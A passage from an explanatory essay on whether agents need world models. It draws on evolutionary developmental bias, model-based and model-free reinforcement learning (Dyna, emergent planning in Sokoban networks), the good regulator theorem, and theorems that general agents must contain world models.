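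The better networks also sped up later evolution. With the connections still frozen, the embryonic patterns evolved towards each of the eight bodies. Populations whose networks had evolved with noise or penalties adapted faster than those whose networks had evolved without either.

The result is good evidence that blind mutation and selection can produce a useful bias in later variation. Nothing in the simulation predicted future environments, and selection never rewarded organisms for being evolvable. But the researchers chose new environments that needed the same parts as the old ones. If a new environment had favoured half a wing, a network that produced only whole wings or none would have done worse than one with no bias. The result also depended on the strength of the penalty, and the network learned nothing when it was too high.

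### Evidence from real organisms

Real gene networks differ from neural networks in ways that limit their memory. In *Phenotypes to remember*, Szilágyi, Szabó and colleagues (2020) point out that a gene's product can't have a negative concentration, whereas models of neural memory often use negative values. A gene network must also guide each embryo to the right adult and keep that adult stable. Szilágyi and colleagues built networks by formula and counted how many routes from embryo to adult each could hold. Each extra gene added only about 0.02 to 0.06 routes. The usual figure for a neural memory is 0.138 patterns per unit, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

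Some animals seem able to recover forms their ancestors had. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes experiments in which researchers induced several species of *Pheidole* ants to produce "supersoldiers", a caste of unusually large soldiers. The review suggests that the ants had kept this developmental programme for 45 to 60 million years without using it. They may have kept it because ordinary soldiers need much of the same machinery, in which case selection was preserving most of the programme.

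Szilágyi and colleagues suggest that developmental memory might also help explain how about 700 species of cichlid fish evolved in Lake Victoria within 15,000 years. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the fish descend from a mixture of two river lineages that already differed in many of the relevant traits, and this inherited genetic variation could explain much of the speed without any learned bias in development. More direct evidence comes from nematode worms. In *Evolution of developmental bias explains divergent patterns of phenotypic evolution*, Picao-Osorio, Bouleau and colleagues (2025) attribute differences in how two groups of nematodes evolved to a developmental bias that had itself evolved.

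### Information, representation and prediction

"Evolution works without a model" can mean that it uses no information about the world, that it has no representations, or that it uses no predictive model to choose variations. The evidence differs for each.

Evolution uses information about the world. Genomes carry a great deal of information about past environments, and each generation starts from them instead of from random DNA.

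The claim that evolution has no representations is probably false too, at least for lineages whose development has changed as Watson describes. The connections in the simulated networks could be used offline, because they reproduced past targets when no environment favoured them. They could also be wrong, since the networks left out one of the eight useful bodies in the populations that evolved with noise or with a penalty on strong connections. And unlike a tree's rings, this record of past targets affected what the lineage did next. It is a thin representation, closer to a remembered route than to a map, and a sceptic who thinks representation requires language will reject it.

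The remaining claim, that evolution uses no predictive model to choose variations, is well supported. A predictive model could be used to estimate how an untried body would do. The network that produced all eight bodies had greatly narrowed the search, cutting the variety of bodies it could produce from 16 bits to 4, which is like going from 65,536 equally likely bodies to 16. But it could not be used to predict which of those bodies would suit the next environment. Organisms still had to develop each body and live in it to test it.

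The narrowing is a prediction in a statistical sense, as a defender of evolutionary learning could point out, because it relies on the future needing familiar parts. Similarly, a thief who tries birthdays first, having noticed that people often choose them as codes, is acting on an expectation about safes. But she can't use this habit to work out whether a particular code will open the safe in front of her, so she has to try it. Learned variation likewise depends on what helped in the past, whether or not it would help now.

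Organisms can also evolve flexible responses without a predictive model. In *On the evolutionary origin of discrete phenotypic plasticity*, a simulated gene network evolved a sensor gene that switched development between different adult forms according to the environment, with no further mutation. The network has a policy for which body to grow in response to each signal, but it has no prediction of what would happen if the organism grew the wrong one.

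Watson accepts this limit, writing in the World Economic Forum article that evolved connections can solve new problems "without looking ahead". *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) goes further than most of this work by proposing that gene networks, metabolisms and ecosystems can learn patterns without natural selection. Natural selection may then serve as a memory for adaptations that arose without it. Even this would be learning from the past, without predicting what an untried variation would do.

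Predictive models begin to guide evolution when animals that have them intervene. A farmer can predict which calves two cattle are likely to have, and an engineer can have a language model suggest variations of a program. But natural populations evolved for billions of years before anyone could do this, so Premise 3 is true if "internal model" means a predictive model that guides the search. This doesn't show that evolution has always been a search without representation. The search must have begun without any memory of past selection, because the first replicators had none to record, but some of their descendants may owe much of their ability to evolve to what earlier selection left in their genes.

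## Planning and reasoning compared with trial and error

Unlike natural selection, an agent with a predictive model can test some of its options before it acts. How much this matters depends on the consequences of mistakes, which premise 1 leaves out because its only criterion is whether an agent eventually reaches its goal.

A hiker who comes to a frozen lake in April can tell that crossing it is dangerous without trying, even if she has never seen the lake, because she knows that ice thins in spring and that thin ice breaks. A learner without a model would have to step onto the ice to find out, and if it drowned, it would learn nothing. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives similar reasons why trial and error is difficult for robots: real trials are slow and expensive, exploratory actions can cause damage, and many real situations can't be reset for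 a second attempt.

A model also lets an agent pursue a new goal without new trials. A driver who knows how her town's streets connect, and not just a memorised list of turns, can work out a route to the pharmacy even if she has only ever driven to the station. Similarly, the survey *World Models* (2026) points out that an artificial agent can keep its learned model when its rewards change and use it to plan for the new ones.

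However, the hiker had to learn her model. She may have broken the ice on a puddle as a child, or heard about someone who fell through. The model saves her from a fatal first mistake because she or somebody else has already made related ones.

### Dennett's four creatures

Dennett arranged the cases between natural selection and human planning in a series, which he described in *Kinds of Minds* (1996):

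1. *Darwinian creatures* behave as their genes dictate. Each organism is one trial, and natural selection removes the failures.
2. *Skinnerian creatures*, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try different actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. One animal can make many trials, provided that no early mistake kills it.
3. *Popperian creatures*, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first test possible actions in an inner model of their surroundings. A bad idea can then die instead of the animal that had it.
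4. *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also think with tools that they get from others, especially words. A hiker who has read about thin ice can avoid a mistake made by someone she never met.

All four kinds of creature generate options and test them, but they differ in what they lose when a test fails. A Skinnerian creature may lose only some effort, and a Popperian creature only a moment spent thinking.

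It can be hard to tell whether an animal is planning or has learned by trial and error. A rat that finds its way through a maze to food might simply be repeating turns that earlier brought rewards. In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let some rats explore a maze for ten days with no food in it. On the eleventh day they put food at the end, and almost immediately these rats made as few errors as rats that had found food there every day. They had apparently learned the layout without any reward to reinforce particular turns.

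In *Planning with Brain-inspired AI*, Arakawa (2020) suggests that experimenters can rule out trial and error by allowing a subject to use each path only once. He also considers the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that psychologists often use to test planning. It is an imperfect test because people can solve it by following a fixed recipe, without searching.

### Learning with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. A model-free agent learns what to do directly from experience, while a model-based agent learns or uses an explicit predictive model of its environment.

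Many model-free agents keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much future reward they will get if they take action $a$ in state $s$ and act well afterwards. Suppose the agent takes this action, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$. A standard method called Q-learning then adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The agent has to visit $s'$ before it can update the estimate, because it cannot predict where the action will lead.

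A model-based agent has an estimate $\hat{p}(s' \mid s,a)$ of the probability that the action leads to each possible next state, and an estimate $\hat{r}(s,a)$ of the immediate reward. It can use them to calculate

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \hat{r}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{p}(s' \mid s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

for any state and action in its model without moving.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton combined the two approaches around 1990 in a design called Dyna. After each real step, a simple Dyna agent does the following:

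1. It adjusts $Q$ by the model-free rule.
2. It records in its model which state and reward followed the action.
3. It picks a state and an action that it has tried before, looks up the result in its model, and applies the model-free rule as if the step had just happened. It repeats this $n$ times.

Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, compares different values of $n$ in a maze with 47 open squares. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for any other step. Each journey from the start to the goal is one episode. With no simulated steps, the agent needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. With five simulated steps per real step, it needed about five episodes, and with 50 it needed about three.

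The experiment used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, with every estimate starting at zero. When the agent first reaches the goal, its estimate for the final move rises to 0.1, and every other estimate stays at zero. In the next episode, the estimate for the move before that can rise to $0.1 \times 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.0095$. Without simulated steps, information about the goal therefore spreads back towards the start by roughly one square per episode. With 50 simulated steps after every real one, it can spread most of the way back during the second episode.

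The simulated steps did not help in the first episode, which took about 1,700 real steps for every value of $n$. Until the agent reached the goal, its model contained no rewards, so simulation could not change its estimates. It had to find the goal by trial and error before it could plan a route there.

### What a model costs

The agent with 50 simulated steps needed fewer real steps because it made 51 adjustments for each one. This is worthwhile for a robot that takes a second to move and a microsecond to compute, but not if real trials are fast and computation is slow.

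Looking many steps ahead can take a lot of computation. An agent with four possible moves at each step has about a trillion sequences of 20 moves to choose from. It can't check them all, so it needs a way to choose which to consider. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) describes web-browsing agents that use explicit world models to simulate how a site will respond. The models improve the agents' decisions, but they may add computation and may not match the policies that use them.

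The agent also has to learn the model. The maze has only 47 squares and four moves, so a table with 188 entries can record what every move does. Predicting what a robot's camera will show after the robot knocks over a cup is much harder. Model-free methods remain far more popular in reinforcement learning, and *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) attributes this to their simplicity and scalability.

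Errors build up over a long simulation. Suppose each simulated step has a 99% chance of being right, and nothing corrects the mistakes. A simulation of 50 steps then has a 61% chance of containing no mistakes, and one of 200 steps has only a 13% chance. An agent can limit this buildup by carrying out only the first action of its plan, observing the result and planning again, which engineers call model predictive control. The simple Dyna agent limits it by simulating one step at a time from squares it has already visited. But even small errors can ruin long forecasts of chaotic systems.

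A wrong model can also stop an agent from discovering the model's error. In another of Sutton and Barto's mazes, a shorter route opened up after the agent had learned a longer one. The ordinary Dyna agent never found the new route. Its model still had a wall there, so more planning made it less likely to explore that part of the maze. Sutton and Barto solved this by giving the agent a bonus for trying moves it hadn't tried for a long time.

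### Planning in agents trained without a model

The two approaches are less distinct than the equations suggest. Many model-free agents store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly. In a maze where each move always has the same result, a Dyna agent's table contains much the same information as these stored experiences, and a simulated step is almost the same as a replayed one.

Agents can also learn to plan without being given a model. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, studied this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small warehouse onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so a single push into a corner can make a level impossible. The researchers used model-free reinforcement learning to train a neural network that had a memory laid out like the board and could process the board several times before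 each move.

Guez and colleagues tested for three behaviours they would expect from a planner: solving new levels, learning from limited data, and doing better with more time to compute. Their network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for a competing design with forward simulation. After training on only 10,000 levels, it did almost as well on new levels as on those 10,000. It also improved by about 5% on harder levels when they made it wait a few steps before its first move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found a similar gain from six extra steps, but a slight drop in performance beyond 16.

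This behaviour suggests planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might produce it too. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks inside a network of the same type. It defines planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them.

They trained simple classifiers to predict, from the network's internal activity, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. These classifiers did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had apparently already computed much of the agent's future route. The planned routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the network had extra time.

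To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first move of the long route as planned. When they altered the agent's represented path, the agent solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random changes of similar size. Altering a box's represented path worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

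This is strong evidence that the plans affect what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker, because it came mostly from examples in which the network abandoned a route that wouldn't work. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later found the mechanism in another network of this type. Parts of that network's memory mark the direction in which a box or the agent will leave each square, and certain connections extend these routes one square at a time. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, so that another route can replace it.

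The connections encode where each move would take a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned model of how the board changes. Erasing what the route-marking parts had stored cut the network's success rate by about 58%, compared with about 11% for the other parts. Strengthening the connections by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. The researchers found the same kinds of connections in four other networks they trained separately.

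"Model-free" therefore describes only how researchers trained these agents, which may still contain a model. Similarly, blind selection produced representations in the block-catching agents because the task required them. The result also undermines one argument against internal models, since the success of model-free training doesn't show that the trained agent works without a model.

But Sokoban is an unusually easy world to model. The whole board is visible, nothing happens by chance, and each push affects only nearby squares. The network's memory also had the same layout as the board, and a similar network without this layout, tested by Guez and colleagues, solved only 74% of levels. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it's still unknown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in any environment.

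*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) reports that a policy for controlling robots contains information about how actions change the robot's surroundings. It describes the policy's training as model-free reinforcement learning, but Zhu classifies OpenVLA as supervised learning from demonstrations. If Zhu is right, the result suggests that a policy can contain a model, but not that trial and error produced that model.

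### Learners and solvers

*Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) compares model-free learners with model-based solvers. Learners use data or experience to find a rule that maps problems to answers, while solvers compute the answer from a description of the problem, without training.

His main example is Atari video games. DQN, a model-free learner, needs a lot of training but then plays quickly by reacting to the screen. IW(1), a planner, tries out possible moves in a simulator and ignores any situation that contains nothing new. Its work therefore grows in proportion to the number of features it tracks, when it could otherwise grow exponentially. IW(1) needs no training and plays about as well as DQN, but one version takes half a second to choose each move.

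The comparison somewhat favors the planner, because IW(1) was given a perfect simulator of each game. Geffner accepts that solvers need models and that learning them from partial observations is difficult. But he argues that solvers are general in a way learners aren't, because they can tackle a new problem immediately, given a suitable description, while learners need experience of related problems. Large language models have since made this difference less important in practice, because their training covers so many kinds of problem. As Zhu points out, the text they learn from also describes many actions and their consequences, so learning to predict that text may give them an implicit model of the world.

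Geffner compares learners to the fast, intuitive "System 1" in psychological theories, and solvers to the slow, analytical "System 2". He thinks general intelligence needs both. Exact reasoning usually takes too long without intuition to guide it, while intuition fails on problems that are too unfamiliar. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, combines them by using a neural network to guide its search and then training the network on the results.

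On the hardest Sokoban levels, one of Guez and colleagues' model-free networks solved 80% in under 48 minutes. An explicit tree search, guided by a smaller network, solved 94% but took ten hours. The search did better if only the number of solved levels counts, as premise 1 suggests, but the network would probably solve more within an hour.

### Whether reasoning needs a world model

People often solve problems by imagining what would happen. For example, someone wondering whether a sofa will fit round a bend in the stairs can picture turning it on its end. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, treats this kind of simulation as central to reasoning. It proposes an agent that uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the sequence whose predicted results best meet its objectives.

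In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as a search through intermediate steps, in which the reasoner uses what it has found so far to choose each step and decide when to stop. They reject the view, for which they cite LeCun's work, that genuine reasoning requires a world model. They say that world models are often critical for robots and other agents that act in physical surroundings, but that making them part of the definition confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. A reasoner can follow the explicit rules of mathematics, formal logic and many puzzles without knowing anything about the physical world.

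They are right that such reasoning doesn't need a model of the physical world, but it may still involve a model of something. A chess player who works out what would follow from moving her knight is predicting how the board will change. The rules of chess give her an exact model of the game, so she didn't have to learn one by trial and error. LeCun could reply that mathematicians also explore an abstract world when they work out what follows from an assumption. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as a "world".

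The difference between planning and trial and error also matters less in closed domains. A student solving a sudoku could work out in her head that a 7 leads to a contradiction, but she can just as well pencil it in and rub it out later, because a wrong 7 on paper does no harm. A computer can likewise try millions of steps in a proof and discard those that lead nowhere. The hiker crossing the frozen lake can't test the ice this way, because a wrong step could break it, and mistakes in much of what people want to do can also cause harm.

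Some problems require both formal rules and knowledge of the physical world. An engineer can solve the equations for a bridge by following the rules of algebra, but to judge whether the equations describe the bridge correctly, she needs to know how steel behaves under a load, preferably before the bridge opens. Success in closed domains such as algebra therefore shows that some reasoning can do without a model of the physical world, but general intelligence must also cover problems that require one.

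## Whether every general agent must contain a world model

The Sokoban networks show that agents trained without a model can end up containing one. Examples can't establish that every general agent must contain one, so several researchers have looked for a proof. In 1970, the cyberneticists Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator keeps some outcome steady despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Control theorists and cognitive scientists adopted the idea that successful control requires a model, but Conant and Ashby had proved much less than they claimed in the title.

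### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that Conant and Ashby's theorem, under several strong assumptions, establishes only that such a regulator has a deterministic policy, which always gives the same response to the same state. Conant and Ashby interpreted this policy as a model of the system.

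Even this isn't true of every good regulator. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that the proof covers only regulators without what Conant and Ashby considered unnecessary complexity. If two responses always have the same effect, a regulator that tosses a coin to choose between them does its job perfectly without being deterministic.

A bigger problem is that a constant policy qualifies as a model. Suppose a cellar stays at the same temperature in any weather as long as its shutters are closed. The best policy is to keep them closed always. This policy is deterministic, so by Conant and Ashby's standard it is a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) mentions similar complaints that the theorem defines "model" and "goodness" too loosely and that its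 proof doesn't clearly support its main claim.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) by giving the regulator a harder task. The regulator receives some information about the system and must store what it may need in a memory before it learns which of many possible games it has to play. If the games are varied enough, a memory that allows the best play in all of them must contain the probability of every state of the system, given what the regulator observed.

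For example, suppose a gambler watches somebody toss a bent coin, and may write one note to herself before a bookmaker offers her a bet on the next toss. If she knows the bet will be at even odds, she only has to write "heads" or "tails". If the bookmaker might offer any odds, she has to write down the probability of heads. She needs a model in the second case because she has to use one observation for many possible goals.

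Virgo and colleagues offer a different repair. They prove that whenever an agent keeps itself or its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which change consistently as new sensor readings arrive. The theorem requires hardly any assumptions, but the beliefs can be trivial. An observer could interpret the closed shutters as having a single, permanent belief that the weather could be anything. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer attributes these beliefs, and that another observer might attribute different ones. Because a belief that allows for every possibility can't be wrong, it isn't a representation under the working definition. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every good regulator has a representation by that definition.

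### A theorem about general agents

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result by considering agents that can pursue many goals over many steps.

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the environment moves to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$. These probabilities never change, the agent can always see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities with a limited error.

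The simplest goals are to be in a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require an agent to achieve several of these subgoals in order, and the number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*, $n$. A goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine, which takes a long series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot has to compare its chances of succeeding at each option.

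The agent's policy takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. Its *failure rate*, $\delta$, is a form of regret. If the best possible policy would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. It must do this for every goal up to depth $n$. Richens and colleagues also assume that the policy never chooses at random, but they assume nothing else about how the agent works or was trained.

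Their Theorem 1 is that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can calculate an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of each probability, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

for any depth above 1. If the true probability is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Depth matters more than reliability. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, but does so for every goal up to depth 10,001, still has a policy that reveals the probability to within about 0.022.

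### How the proof recovers a probability

The proof gives a procedure for inferring what the agent must know from the bets it takes. Suppose a robot sometimes slips when it drives up a ramp, and we want to find the probability $p$ that it reaches the top.

1. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can turn left, then try the ramp 50 times and reach the top *at most* $k$ times. Or it can turn right, then try the ramp 50 times and reach the top *more than* $k$ times.
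2. We look only at its first action. Turning left or right commits it to one of the two bets.
3. We ask again for each value of $k$ from 0 to 50. When $k$ is 0, turning left wins only if every attempt fails. When $k$ is 50, turning left is certain to win.
4. We find the lowest $k$ at which the robot turns left. Dividing this number by 50 gives an estimate of $p$.

After each attempt, the robot must return to the foot of the ramp. It always can, because it can reach any state from any other and there is no time limit, so its chance of winning each bet depends only on $p$. The goal has depth 101, because each of the 50 attempts adds two subgoals (trying the ramp, and the result) and the first turn adds one more.

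If $p$ is 0.5, the probability of at most 24 successes is 44%, and the probability of more than 24 is 56%. At $k = 25$ these two figures swap, so a perfect robot switches from right to left at 25. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 has to switch there too. If it turned left at $k = 24$, it would have only 80% of the best possible chance, but it needs at least 90%. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from 23 to 27, but even then its switching point puts $p$ between 0.46 and 0.54. The proof's error bound of 0.075 is looser than these results because it uses an inequality that holds for any probability distribution.

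Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives the whole world model. The agent only has to be good at these bets, not at every imaginable goal.

However, the model can miss rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error at depth 101 with $\delta = 0.1$ could be as large as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. A robot that explodes on one climb in a thousand could do well on these bets without the danger being detectable from its policy, because 50 attempts usually pass without an explosion.

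### Agents with only immediate goals

The bound on the error fails at depth 1 because it would require dividing by zero. Richens and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about agents whose goals all concern the next step. They found that even a perfect agent of this kind doesn't need a world model, because its policy puts no limit on any of the probabilities.

To see why, suppose that every action has the same effect. The agent can't choose badly, so any pattern of choices is optimal whatever the probabilities are, and we can't infer the probabilities from its choices. In a less extreme environment, the agent does need to know which action is most likely to reach each target. A commuter might know that the bus is more punctual than the tram without knowing how punctual either is. This is useful information about the world, but she couldn't use it to work out how likely she is to catch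 two connections in a row.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) connects this result to the weakness in the good regulator theorem. A constant policy, such as keeping the shutters closed, can be good enough for immediate control, but it fails when an agent has to coordinate several steps.

### An experiment on recovering the model

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and then queried them.

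The mean error in the recovered model fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average regret to 0.04, so an agent has to handle goals four times as deep for the error to halve. With goals of depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Asking the agents about much deeper goals reduced the error only a little, presumably because their knowledge was limited.

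Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement of a limited failure rate on all goals. The procedure still worked well, which suggests that good average performance may be enough. But each agent already had an explicit model, which it had learned from its experience and used to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find an existing model, but doesn't test whether agents trained without models develop them.

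### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

The original theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can observe the full state of its environment. Cifuentes (2026) removes both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that randomises can partly hide its ignorance by spreading its choices over both bets, so the recovered model is less accurate. At depth 101, with $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error can be up to about 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent. The failure rate must also be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a fair coin between the two bets always has at least half of the best possible chance of success, and no model can be recovered from its choices.

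Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. We can ask an agent whether it would rather bet on one success or on a run of failures. If success has a probability of 20%, a good agent will bet on the failures when the run is seven long (21%), but on the success when the run is eight long (17%). We can infer from where it switches that the probability of success is close to 20%.

His theorem for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. With no time limit, wandering at random until it has happened to try the ramp 50 times works as well as any other method. Only the agent's first decision matters. The goals in the proof therefore test an agent's ability to compare probabilities much more than its ability to find its way around. Cifuentes notes that the wandering agent could achieve a goal without realising it, and that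 a time penalty might make the result false.

The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and it always observes the same thing, it can achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the hidden states. Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* proves that, in environments with hidden states, an agent must contain a different kind of model, one that predicts observations. The proof requires that the agent be optimal for a rich enough class of goals and that researchers can keep resetting the environment to question it again.

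Nayebi replaces the guarantee for every goal with a limit on *average* regret, which is much easier for a real agent to meet. His theorems also cover agents that randomise and environments with hidden states, where they show that an agent needs memory. Suppose an agent in a hotel lobby has to bet on whether the lift will come. The probability is 90% if it saw the lift working earlier, and 10% if it saw an engineer taking the lift apart. The lobby looks the same in both cases. An agent that can't remember which it saw has to bet the same way in both, so its chance of winning averages 50% when it could have been 90%, a regret of 44%. An agent with lower regret on such bets must have a memory that differs between the two cases. The simulated worms and block-catching agents needed memory for much the same reason.

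But the agent needs to know only as much as its goals require. If it only takes simple bets on whether something will happen, it will bet the same way when the probability is 60% as when it is 90%. Nayebi proves that no one can recover the exact probabilities from these bets. Recovering them becomes possible when the agent has to compare the event with lotteries of many different known probabilities, because then, like Wentworth's gambler, it has to know the probability itself and not just which outcome is more likely.

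### One goal, many goals and changing environments

An agent with a single goal can manage with far less information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent whose policy is optimal for one reward function, which can be any function that doesn't reward all states equally. If we initially know nothing about the environment, learning this policy gives us exactly

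$$\text{number of states} \times \log_2(\text{number of actions})$$

bits of information about it.

The proof uses symmetry. With 5 actions in each of 20 states, there are $5^{20}$ possible policies, or about 95 trillion. Swapping the effects of two actions in some state turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so each policy is optimal in an equal share of all possible environments. Nearly every environment has only one optimal policy, so learning which policy is best narrows the possible environments to about one in 95 trillion. That is about 46 bits of information about the environment.

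A full description of this environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits is very little. An agent can use 46 bits to record the right action in each state, but not to work out what to do if the reward changes. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside the agent. An optimal agent for a single goal must therefore contain some information about its world, but this may be far less than a complete model.

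In an earlier paper, *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt studied agents that have to cope with changes in their environment instead of new goals. They proved that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. For example, a low barometer reading usually goes with stormy weather. A sailor can use the barometer to plan her voyages without knowing whether the weather moves the needle or the other way around. But if somebody jams the needle, she has to know which causes which to tell whether a storm is still possible.

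Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Definitions of general intelligence usually include a wide range of environments, so a generally intelligent agent may need a causal model as well as the probabilities in Theorem 1.

### Evolution and the first attempt

These bets test what an agent knows before it has tried anything. We state the goal, and the agent's first action commits it to one bet, with no chance to choose again. Nayebi calls this a "one-shot binary commitment".

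Evolution doesn't work like this. In the Illinois maize, for example, mutations didn't depend on whether the breeders wanted more oil or less. Suppose that a population had to take the robot's bets, and that mutation decided at random whether each organism turned left or right. Half of the organisms would take each bet, so when one bet was certain to win, half would lose and the population's failure rate would be 0.5. Cifuentes's theorem for randomising agents stops applying at that rate, and the organisms could reach it without any information about the ramp. They could even get back to the ramp by wandering at random, without knowing the way.

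If the losers can try again, even a very unlikely bet will eventually win. When the ramp's success probability $p$ is 0.5, the chance of reaching the top at most 10 times in 50 is about 1 in 84,000. A process that always took this bet would lose tens of thousands of times, on average, before it won. By the standard of premise 1, it would still have fulfilled its goal as fully as a robot that chose correctly and won at once. We could learn almost nothing about the ramp from its choice, because it would eventually win for any value of $p$ below 1. With unlimited retries, a process can therefore fulfill its goal without the knowledge that the theorem requires.

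The theorem doesn't refute premise 3, since a search that can fail and try again doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. It applies much more directly to the organisms that evolution produces. A population facing the same bet for many generations could evolve to take the better side, but it might have to start again whenever $k$ changed. Organisms that took the better side for every $k$ on the first attempt would meet the conditions, and their policy would contain the probability, even though blind variation and selection had produced that policy.

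Organisms often have only one attempt at a task. A hare can't use trial and error to learn which of two routes leads past a lynx if the first mistake kills it. Richens and colleagues suggest that this pressure could explain why animals evolved world models, and with them abilities such as imagining alternatives and reasoning about causes. They contrast this with theories that attribute these abilities to special conditions, such as complicated social lives or uncertain food supplies.

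The theorem is weak evidence for this hypothesis. It shows what an animal must contain if it succeeds at a wide range of long tasks without practice, but not whether any animal's ancestors had to perform such tasks, or whether selection could find a policy that performed them. Many organisms face a narrow range of tasks and manage with reflexes, as Brooks's robots did in offices. A bacterium that swims towards food may need only the small amount of information that suffices for a single goal.

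Evolution's success without a predictive model therefore doesn't show that a general agent could do without one, because evolution can continue after failures that most agents couldn't recover from. If general intelligence includes doing well at unfamiliar long tasks on the first attempt, the theorem counts strongly against the claim that models are unnecessary, but it doesn't count against that claim at all if eventual success is enough.

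### Whether the agent uses the model

Theorem 1 shows that the agent's policy encodes the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the agent uses this information as a model, for example to plan, and they make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense.

Suppose the robot contains only a table that lists whether to turn left or right for each value of $k$, with a few more entries for getting back to the ramp. We could recover $p$ by finding where the entries change, but the robot only looks up one entry at a time and never predicts what will happen on the ramp. The person asking the questions puts the information together, a little like a botanist who dates a drought by a tree's rings.

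The important difference between the table and the rings is that the robot's behaviour depends on the table's entries. If somebody made the ramp more slippery, the table would lead the robot to make bad bets. The table is therefore arguably a representation under the working definition, but it is less clear whether it is an internal model. An agent can use an internal model to predict outcomes, whereas this robot would have to ask itself 51 questions and find where its answers changed.

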